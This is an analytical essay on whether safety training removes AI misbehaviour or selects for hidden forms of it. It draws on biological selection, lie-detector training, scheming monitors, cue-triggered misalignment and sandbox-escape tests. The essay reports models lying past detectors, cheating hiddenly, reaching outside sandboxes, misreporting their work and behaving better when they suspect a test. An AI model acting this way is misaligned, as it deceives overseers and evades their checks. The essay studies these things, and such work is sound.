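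The pessimist replies with examples of breeding that went wrong. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay less. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae. The optimist answers that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought about what they are really selecting for. It is reasonable to advise developers to think about this, but they can't fully do so when they don't know what their detector misses. Gradient descent's precision doesn't solve this problem, because it follows the grader's judgments more closely than breeding could, even when they are wrong.

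### The mathematics they share

In 1970 the geneticist George Price found a simple way to account for any change in a population's average trait:

change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in each individual's trait)

Fitness here is relative to the population's average. In the weeded field, each look-alike has a trait value of 1 and every other weed has 0, so the average is the look-alikes' share, 1%. In the first weeding, 90% of the look-alikes and 10.8% of all weeds survive, so the look-alikes' relative fitness is 0.9 ÷ 0.108, or about 8.3. The covariance is then 1% × 8.3 − 1%, or about 7.3 percentage points, and the share rises to 8.3%, as in the original table. The second term is zero because weeding doesn't change any plant's leaves.

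Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both natural selection and gradient descent from this equation. An intermediate step is the equation biologists name after Russell Lande:

change in average traits = **G** × **β**

**β**, the selection gradient, gives each trait's effect on fitness with the other traits held constant. **G**, the genetic covariance matrix, describes how much each trait varies and which traits are inherited together. Frank instead uses the covariance of the traits themselves. If the population's trait values converge towards a single point, **β** becomes the ordinary gradient that gradient descent uses, and a step-size rule replaces **G**.

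The Price equation is a rearranged definition of an average, so it holds for every kind of change, and its applying to training is less of a discovery than it may seem. In a population of one, the covariance is zero and all the change falls into the second term. On a literal reading of the equation, then, an update to a single set of weights is a change in an individual, not selection.

Lande's equation is more useful because it shows what happens to traits that nobody selects. Suppose visible and hidden cheating each have a variance of 0.4, and selection acts only against visible cheating, with a gradient of −0.5. Visible cheating falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the covariance between the two is 0.3, hidden cheating also falls, by 0.15. If the covariance is −0.1, hidden cheating rises by 0.05. The farm foxes resemble the first case, since breeding for calm behavior also weakened their response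 to stress. The bullying among the hens was an unwelcome side effect.

Shared weights have a similar effect inside a network. For a small update that reduces visible cheating:

change in hidden cheating ≈ −step size × (gradient of visible cheating · gradient of hidden cheating)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If both kinds of cheating rely on the same circuits, training against one weakens the other. If the circuits that suppress visible cheating also make hidden cheating more likely, the same training increases hidden cheating. Developers could calculate the dot product for any cheating they can produce on demand, but not for kinds they don't know about.

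### Three behaviors in one training run

Although a training run has no population of models, a model has a population of possible responses, each with its own probability. The replicator equation describes how such a population changes when behaviors compete:

rate of change of *p* = *p* × (*r* − average reward)

Here *p* is a behavior's probability and *r* is its reward. Biologists use the equation to describe types of animal that reproduce at different rates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules also become this equation when their steps are very small, which Börgers and Sarin proved for one such rule in 1997.

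Suppose a model is honest 50% of the time, cheats visibly 40% of the time and cheats in a hidden way 10% of the time. The grader gives honest answers 1 and visible cheating −1. It mistakes hidden cheating for honesty and gives it 1 too. The average reward is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the rates of change are:

honest: 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.40

visible cheating: 0.4 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.48

hidden cheating: 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.08

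These changes in probability add up to zero because the model always gives some response, even if it is a refusal. When training removes one behavior, its probability goes to others, whereas a weeded field can stay bare. Honesty gets five-sixths of that probability here only because it was five times as common as hidden cheating.

Now suppose hidden cheating earns a reward of 2, perhaps because it makes the work look better than honest work does. The average reward becomes 0.3, and the rates become +0.35 for honesty, −0.52 for visible cheating and +0.17 for hidden cheating. The table shows both cases. From each row to the next, the ratio of honesty to visible cheating quadruples.

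| | Honest, if hidden earns 1 | Visible | Hidden | Honest, if hidden earns 2 | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Stage 1 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Stage 2 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Stage 3 | 82.5% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 38.3% | 0.5% | 61.2% |

With equal rewards, training cuts total cheating from 50% to 17.5%, though nearly all the remaining cheating is hidden. With the higher reward, honesty rises for a while and then collapses. A developer who tracked only visible cheating would slightly prefer the higher-reward run at every stage.

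How well the replicator equation fits depends on the training method. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links it to the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each update by how much it changes the probabilities of different actions. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) finds the same equation with extra terms for random variation in rewards. These terms matter less when the learning rate is low.

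The plain gradient behaves differently, in a way that favors honesty in this example. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified model in which each behavior has an adjustable score that raises its probability. Each score changes at the rate *p* × (*r* − average reward), where *p* is the behavior's probability and *r* is its reward, so a rare behavior's score barely moves. They proved that when two behaviors earn the same top reward, the more common one keeps gaining on the other. In the example with equal rewards, their formulas imply that hidden cheating falls to about 3% by the time visible cheating has fallen to 1%, rather than rising to 16.5%.

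Rarity did not handicap the look-alikes in a rice paddy, and it gave moths an advantage against blue jays. But a handicap on rare behaviors helps only if honesty starts out more common than hidden cheating. On tasks where a model usually cheats in a hidden way, the same handicap would squeeze out honesty. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that a behavior with a strictly higher reward eventually wins, however rare it is at first.

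### Random mistakes and repeated ones

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, to natural selection. GRPO scores each response against its group's average, as in the cheating experiment with planted hints. They trained a small model to write Python code with a grader that made deliberate mistakes. The result depended on the share of good solutions the grader accepted minus the share of bad ones it accepted. The model improved when this difference was positive and got worse when it was negative. The theory predicts that mistakes only slow improvement as long as the difference stays positive.

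That assumes the grader's mistakes fall at random. If they do, the result is reassuring for safety training, because a grader that missed a fifth of all cheating would still drive cheating out. In the three-behavior example, the grader accepts all the honest answers and a fifth of the cheating, a difference of 0.8. If that fifth were a random sample, every kind of cheating would get an average reward of −0.6 and die out. If the grader always misses the same kind, that kind becomes a growing share of the cheating, and the difference shrinks towards zero. Training then stalls with some of the cheating still in place. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that a grader's error rates can drift as the model changes.

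### What a gradient can do that a weeder can't

When a weeder spares a plant, all its genes survive, including those that had nothing to do with its escape. Similarly, the DNA beside the malaria parasites' missing gene spread along with the deletion. Gradient descent is more precise because it calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the probability of the response the grader has just scored, and changes the weights with the largest effect the most. The update therefore concentrates on the parts of the network that produced the response. But it doesn't distinguish between a good reason for the response and a bad one if both made the response more likely.

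Because all the model's behaviors share one set of weights, an update can also change responses that the model never gave in training. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it only on A questions, rewarding correct answers. It became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

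In one respect this is a very pure form of selection, since the training mostly changed how often each character appeared rather than the characters themselves. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because weeding one field doesn't normally change the weeds in a field that nobody weeds. The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers built in both the characters and the labels. It shows that gradient training can work by selecting among existing variants, but not how often it does.

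Spillover can also be helpful. If a model is honest on a hundred kinds of task because of one general habit, strengthening that habit on ten of them should make the model more honest on the other ninety. Astra's restraint with the planted flags may be an example.

Supervised training differs most from selection because it supplies the right answer, which a farmer weeding a rice field cannot do. Suppose a model is honest only 1% of the time and cheats visibly the other 99%. With rewards of 1 for honesty and −1 for cheating, the average reward is −0.98. In the simplified model with one score per behavior, reinforcement learning raises the score for honesty at an average rate of 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.02. Training on an honest example raises it at a rate of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which is 50 times as fast. This difference in speed is probably why a short round of supervised training rescued the smaller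 model in He and colleagues' experiment, though the effect of such training was often shallow.

### Can reinforcement learning create new behavior?

In the replicator equation, a behavior with a probability of zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen what a model already does but can't reliably take it beyond that. They cite a 2025 study of reasoning problems by Yue and colleagues, which found that training mainly improved a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, while the range of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts sometimes shrank.

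If this holds for misbehavior, it would be hard for reinforcement learning to produce a disguise that the original model never uses. The situation would resemble the one on Kauai, where parasitic flies hunted singing crickets for over a decade before a silent one appeared.

The limit may not be so firm. Language models give almost every response at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on whether a behavior occurs during training. One that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 100 times in a million. Training also changes how often behaviors occur. Suppose a disguise takes two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, so that they occur together once in 10,000 responses. If the first step earns a reward by itself and rises to 50%, the pair occurs once in 200. Microbes can acquire resistance to two drugs in the same way when one drug runs out. Rad and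 colleagues' theory can't account for this because it treats the behaviors as a fixed list. Yue and colleagues studied reasoning, so their result is only indirect evidence about concealment.

### Mutation and gradients on the same model

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a way to train a language model that is much closer to mutation and selection than gradient descent is. The method makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to their weights and scores each copy's performance. It then moves the original weights in the direction of the noise added to the copies that scored well. No copy survives to the next round, so even this isn't quite evolution, but the method never calculates a gradient inside the network.

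Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared this method with GRPO on the same model, which has four billion weights. The tasks were arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. The first row of the table is for models each trained on a single task, and the other rows are for models trained on all four in turn.

| | Before training | Evolution strategies, 100 rounds per task | GRPO |
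|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the four tasks | 57.4% | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| Distance the weights moved | | 173 | 1.84 |
| Weights that barely changed | | 2% | 88% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Score on an instruction-following test | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 94 times as far, and in an almost unrelated direction. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of the distance to a random walk. Each copy's noise affects billions of weights, and only a little of it helps with the task. The rest is carried along with the helpful part, much as DNA beside a favored gene spreads with it.

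This supports the view that gradients are more precise than mutation. On average, GRPO also changed performance on untrained tasks less, but the results for evolution strategies varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. GRPO did slightly lower the model's score for following instructions. The experiment shows that two models can pass the same tests after very different changes to their weights. None of the tasks involved misbehavior, so it doesn't show which method would be more likely to leave hidden misbehavior behind.

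### Training as a filter

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* treats training as a filter on the models that developers might end up with. A scheming model deceives its developers to pursue its own aims, and a monitor is meant to detect this. In the post's example, a training process has a 30% chance of producing an aligned model, a 60% chance of producing a schemer that the monitor can detect, and a 10% chance of producing one that it can't.

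Suppose that training against the monitor rules out the detectable schemers and does nothing else. The other two possibilities then have to share all the probability:

chance of an undetectable schemer = 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25

The chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 25%. To allow for training that does more than filter, the post introduces a number *R*, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. With *a* for the starting chance of an aligned model, *d* for a detectable schemer and *u* for an undetectable one:

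chance of an undetectable schemer after training = *u* ÷ (*u* + *R* × *a*)

This is no higher than *u* if *u* + *R* × *a* is at least 1. Since *a* + *d* + *u* = 1, the condition becomes:

*R* ≥ 1 + *d* ÷ *a* = 1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 3

Training must therefore favor aligned models over undetectable schemers at least threefold to keep the chance of an undetectable schemer from rising. That chance is 14% if *R* is 2 and about 5% if *R* is 6. The threshold is lower when detectable scheming is less common. With *a* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.2, it would be about 1.3.

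The post concludes that training probably makes things worse unless it favors aligned models strongly enough. That depends on how much more harm an undetectable schemer does than a detectable one. The filter cuts the total chance of a scheming model from 70% to 25%. If an undetectable schemer does *k* times as much harm, filtering changes expected harm from 0.6 + 0.1*k* to 0.25*k*, which is an increase only if *k* is above 4. The value of *k* may well be that high if developers would catch a detectable schemer before it did much damage. The post accepts that training could be worthwhile if developers were about to hand over so much control that even a detectable schemer would be a disaster.

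A more basic problem is that the three categories are fixed, whereas real training changes a detectable schemer into something else. In the example, pure filtering has the same result as turning a quarter of the detectable schemers into undetectable ones and reforming the rest (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25). If Clymer is right that honesty is much easier to learn than robust concealment, the proportion that become undetectable could be far lower. At 5%, the chance of an undetectable schemer would rise only from 10% to 13%. For it to fall below 10%, training would also have to reform some undetectable schemers, which the monitor never flags.

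Commenters on the post point out that the line between detectable and undetectable schemers is blurry and depends on effort, clues and luck. One commenter suspects that an undetectable schemer would first have to pass through a detectable stage. Training against the monitor at that stage might then produce an undetectable schemer.

Nobody has measured *R* either. The post suggests building several monitors whose mistakes are unrelated, training against some and testing with the others, much as a second chlamydia test exposed the hidden variant in Finland. But one commenter doubts that enough unrelated monitors exist yet. Good results in the tested situations also might not carry over to others. The commenter mainly objects that training against a monitor ruins it for measurement. The post's author replies that when failures are frequent and each does little harm, seeing the same ones repeatedly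 is of little use.

### Choosing among training runs

The filter matches almost exactly the practice of discarding any model that the monitor catches and training another from scratch. This is selection in the ordinary sense, because developers remove whole models without changing any. With the post's numbers, four in ten models would pass, so developers would need 2.5 attempts on average, and a quarter of the models that passed would be undetectable schemers.

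That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but successive runs usually share data and methods. If the shared recipe always produces schemers, discarding one and repeating the process will only produce another. Developers can instead change the recipe, since a failed model may help them find what to fix. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra removed one model, and its effect on later models depends on what the company learned from the failure.

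Choosing among finished models is also a weak way to produce a disguise, because a developer who picks one of ten candidates can select only a disguise that one of them already has. Updates within a training run are more like generations of weeding, because each one builds on the last. Thousands of them could produce a disguise that no early version of the model had, or they could instead make the model thoroughly honest.

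Choosing which model to release can affect later models. Developers tend to reuse the data and methods behind a model that passed its tests, so its successors may inherit any flaw that the tests missed. The risk is greater if developers use the same test to train a model and to decide whether to release it, because the test is likely to miss the same flaws both times.

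## What happens to language models when visible misbehavior is trained away?

In the three-behavior example, visible cheating earned −1, honesty earned 1 and hidden cheating could earn 2. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained real language models with the same three rewards and a lie detector. Some became mostly honest, while others lied in almost every answer.

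### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the background facts, so the researchers could check for lies without relying on the detector.

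The set-up imitates a company that can't afford to check everything carefully. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie, while expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. The detector uses the model's internal activity to pick out suspicious answers, which go to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples and simulated the reviewers with a formula that turns rewards into choices. The simulated reviewers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave say that the reviewers choose a detected lie over the truth 5% of the time, although their formula gives about 12%.

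They then trained Meta's Llama models in two ways. In GRPO, the model writes answers and a second model, trained on the reviewers' choices, scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works offline, so the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers and doesn't generate new ones during training.

If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie earns:

(1 − *d*) × 2 + *d* × (−1) = 2 − 3*d*

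A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so telling the truth has the higher average reward once *d* exceeds one third. With GRPO, exceeding that threshold was far from enough to prevent deception. When the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the trained models.

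| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, the average lie in the original examples would have received a reward of only about 0.3, less than a third of the reward for the truth. But the detector missed some kinds of lie more than others, and GRPO moved the model towards those kinds, which still received a reward of 2. An offender in the inspection game who could choose a reliably hidden violation would likewise ignore the average chance of getting caught.

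### Why some of the models stayed honest

Some models became honest even though undetected lies earned the most in every run. One reason is that a good detector leaves few successful lies to learn from. With about 60,000 pairs of answers, a detector that catches 95% of lies misses about 3,000, while one that catches 57% misses about 26,000. Cundy and Gleave think that at high detection rates, the scoring model didn't learn from the few lies that got through, so it gave low scores even to lies that the detector would have missed.

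That kind of honesty depends on the scoring model having no access to the true rewards. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful scoring model that did have access, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. But these lie detectors get more accurate as models grow, and Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models with one, three and eight billion weights.

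A higher detection rate also means more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. To catch 99.8%, it had to flag about a quarter of truthful answers, all of which would go to the expensive reviewers.

Exploration matters too. A model trained with GRPO tries several answers to the same question and learns which score well. DPO gives a model only one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn why one lie succeeded and another failed. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, a model that lied as often as reviewers preferred lies would lie about 17% of the time (0.18 × 73% + 0.82 × 5%). The DPO model lied 15% of the time, so it seems to have learned roughly how often reviewers prefer lies, but not which lies they prefer. Developers can't simply switch to DPO, though, because methods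 that let a model explore usually produce better models.

The last factor is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers often use to keep a model's writing sensible:

score = reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

An undetected lie receives 1 more unit of reward than the truth, but training subtracts a penalty of *β* for each unit the model moves from its starting point. If the starting model is honest, lying therefore increases the net reward only while it moves the model less than 1 ÷ *β* units away. The limit is 10 units when *β* is 0.1, the usual setting in the experiment, and 20 units when it is 0.05. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as *β* rose. When *β* was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. The penalty therefore discourages concealed lying, although it mattered much less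 when the detector caught about 90% of lies. It is unclear whether developers could use it for the largest models, because they now tend to set *β* very low when they train models to reason.

In the model that lied 93% of the time, almost all the answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms. The Finnish chlamydia variant similarly produced weak test signals.

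Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and monitoring that plays no part in training. The thresholds come from one set of examples with simulated reviewers, so they may not hold elsewhere. The experiment also always rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. There is less reason to expect the same result where an undetected lie gets no more reward than an honest answer.

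### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

A model can also keep hidden misbehavior when nothing rewards hiding it. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehavior that is absent on standard tests and appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. They built on an earlier finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave much more widely. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, for example. Developers can try to prevent this broader misbehavior by mixing good examples with the bad ones or by training on good ones afterwards.

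To test the effect of mixing harmful and safe training data, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions unrelated to cooking, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing. When the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same complaint about a road trip.

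The effect was larger with insecure code. The cue was an instruction to answer in a format that resembled code, although the questions were unrelated to programming.

| Insecure code in the training mixture | GPT-4o, with the cue | GPT-4.1, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. Standard tests could therefore hardly distinguish a model trained mostly on good examples from one trained mostly on bad ones. Reducing the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% also had little effect on GPT-4o's behavior when the cue was present.

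Adding good examples afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, but the models trained on 90% insecure code had reached 25% with the same cue. The comparison is rough because the training differed, but it suggests that the later conversations removed most of the cued misbehavior as well as the visible kind.

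Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies they studied often reduced misbehavior under cues, but none eliminated it. One exception to the reductions involved inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior seem acceptable, to make the model less likely to adopt it in general. Models trained to take on Hitler's persona after a certain formatting instruction gave his name as their own in 31% of answers to prompts with that instruction. After inoculation, the rate was at most 1% in seven of ten models. When the prompt included both the formatting instruction and the inoculating instruction, the rate was close to 100%.

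A model can keep misbehaving in response to a cue without any pressure to hide. In these experiments, no detector penalised the model and no reward went to answers that passed a test. A model can fit its training examples by changing its behavior either in general or when a cue is present, or by doing some of both. Ordinary conversations correct the general behavior, but they contain few of the cues, so training on them does little to change what the model does when one appears. The correction generalises incompletely, much as smallpox persisted in Central Java among people the vaccinators had missed, without any change in the virus.

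If training has selected for lies that a detector misses, developers need a detector that misses different ones. If training has simply not reached some situations, they need to train in those situations, and a better detector won't help unless they also use it there. To do that, they have to know which situations to include, which can be difficult. Dubiński and colleagues found cues easily because they knew what the bad examples looked like, but a developer with millions of examples from many sources may not.

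A more realistic case involved models that had learned to exploit flaws in their graders. Dubiński and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and others in which safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misbehavior in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the misbehavior remained in tests where the models acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that misbehavior tied to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

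### Has training ever removed the underlying trait?

The best evidence that training against a lie detector can make a model more honest comes from Cundy and Gleave's experiments. With the detector that caught 95% of lies, their GRPO model lied in only 8% of its answers, and its detector scores were very similar to those of truthful answers. A model that had only learned to stay under the detector's threshold would probably have looked more like the deceptive model, whose scores bunched between those of the truthful answers and the threshold. The check against the background facts also suggests that the model became more honest.

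Dubiński and colleagues also found training conditions that left much less misbehavior behind. They taught models to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculating instruction, and then tested them on other questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, two cues related to the instruction produced no misaligned answers. The exact instruction still produced them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the examples came from another model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included written reasoning, and the related cues produced hardly more misbehavior than in the original model.

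They also cite a study by Vaugrante and others in which models rated themselves as more harmful after becoming broadly misaligned, and as less harmful after corrective training. If those ratings are accurate, the training changed more than the answers to a few test questions. But a model's description of itself is weak evidence, since training could change it without changing the behavior.

These results make it hard to argue that safety training only teaches models to hide misbehavior. They don't show that training removes it completely, because researchers can test only the cues they think of. He and colleagues' cheating experiment showed that durability is a separate problem, and none of the other experiments tested whether further training would bring the trait back.

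### Can developers avoid training on a proxy?

A proxy is something developers can measure that stands in for what they want, such as a reviewer's opinion that an answer looks honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* presents the case for using proxies carefully. It quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of models, arguing that all training relies on proxies, including human ratings, another model's ratings and hand-picked examples of good answers. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on what a model does but forbid training on its internal activity. In his view, researchers should find out by experiment which proxies are safe.

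The essay adds that the results so far are encouraging. Models trained on such proxies are helpful and honest in most situations, and a developer who starts with a mostly honest model is less likely to end up with one that schemes. The essay also lists exceptions collected by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Current models oversell unfinished work, play down problems and sometimes cheat. One would expect these faults if graders reward work that looks finished. They could also come from lax grading, in which case better grading might remove them.

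Critics of training on proxies disagree about what developers should train on. Mowshowitz, whom the essay quotes, would let them train on a model's final output but never on the methods they use to inspect how the model produced it, because they need those methods to find out what has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is the best-known evidence for this position. It found that penalizing a model's stated reasoning reduced cheating somewhat but left almost all the remaining cheating undetected. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on outputs, because it rewards bad behavior that looks good and leaves the faults that are hardest to find.

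Another critic, Steven Byrnes, expects very advanced AI to keep learning after its release, and thinks that learning to achieve goals will gradually erase the good habits it gained from earlier training. According to the essay, developers could counter this by continuing safety training throughout, much as people interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. Cundy and Gleave's experiment can't settle this, because their models stopped learning when training ended.

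Wentworth's position is the hardest to act on, because rejecting every proxy would rule out nearly all current safety training. The one alternative the essay mentions, writing the desired aims directly into a model, requires a much deeper understanding of the model's internals than anyone has now. Nanda wants to study which internal measurements are safe to train on, while Mowshowitz wants to keep some measurements out of training. A developer can do both, and the essay recommends dividing proxies between training and evaluation.

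That compromise, like the proposal to divide scheming monitors in the same way, requires proxies whose mistakes are unrelated. The encouraging record is also somewhat circular, since people judge whether models are honest partly by whether their answers look honest. Cundy and Gleave avoided this by writing questions whose true answers they knew, but nobody has known answers to check against for most of what a model does in everyday use.

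### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tests its recent models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which can make the improvement hard to interpret.

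The older model's high rate pointed to a real problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5 and internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of those runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Reducing this behavior would therefore be worthwhile if the improvement extends beyond the tests.

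*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes scenarios that each give a model a routine task and put something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives results for more than 1,700 scenarios. The rate of using outside resources without reasonable justification was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Although these newest models rarely misused outside resources, they still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

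Anthropic isn't sure why, but 杨 reports that its researchers think examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped. At least four explanations fit the scores, and they predict different behavior outside the test.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Training weakened the tendency itself | Few violations even when the model takes the situation to be real |
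| The model behaves well when it suspects a test | Many more violations when it has no such suspicion |
| Training covered only situations like the test | Violations with unfamiliar kinds of boundary, whether or not the model suspects a test |
| Misbehavior shifted to forms the test doesn't count | Steady or rising rates of other faults, such as misreporting its work |

For the second explanation, the flexible mosquito's, to fully account for Mythos 5.2's overall rule-breaking rate of 3.1%, the model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that it breaks the rules as often as Mythos 5 (39%) when it thinks a scenario is real, and never when it suspects a test.

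cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a lower figure from a different set of tests. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. If 43% also applied in the sandbox, and the model never broke the rules in those cases, its rate in the rest would be:

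3.1% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5.4%

That is still only about a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5. On these assumptions, the model's suspicion that it is being tested explains a small part of the improvement. But a weakened sandbox with a convenient file outside it may be easier to recognize as a test than the average audit, and the judge may have missed some cases. As the post points out, Anthropic's safety document for the model has little information about how much awareness changes its behavior, or in which direction.

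### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct approach is to keep the task the same and change only what the model is told about it. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

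| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results give some support to the first two explanations. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than the older model (34% against 57%), which could mean that the tendency had weakened. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths, so its behavior depends heavily on signs that it is being measured. Such signs might also explain some of the fall from 57% to 34%, if Fable 5.2 sometimes detected a test without being told.

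There was also weak evidence for the fourth explanation. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than earlier models across a broader set of tests, but closer reading showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions. It seemed to exaggerate its results and exploit weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did. These findings are tentative. The work took a couple of days, the table covers a single task chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and the post's author no longer thought its original title, which called the model paranoid, was right.

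A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better. OpenAI researchers compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied behaved worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but explaining what the test was for changed its behavior a lot, for the better if the stated purpose was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. The line that affected Fable 5.2 also described what the test measured, so the two findings are compatible. How often a model suspects a test is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether its score is too good or too bad.

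The same ambiguity affects one of Anthropic's remedies. 杨 reports that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Perhaps the models had often been unsure what was allowed. But such instructions also suggest that somebody cares about the boundary and may be watching it. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing runs that state the rule, runs that mention only that someone is measuring behavior, and runs that do neither.

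Testing the third explanation would require boundaries that didn't appear in training, preferably designed by people who haven't seen the training tasks. Testing the fourth would require measuring other faults alongside sandbox violations, as the Chilean researchers did with hidden and "frozen" hake. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the model's safety document in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. The evidence is compatible with that view, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would persist in situations the model takes to be real.

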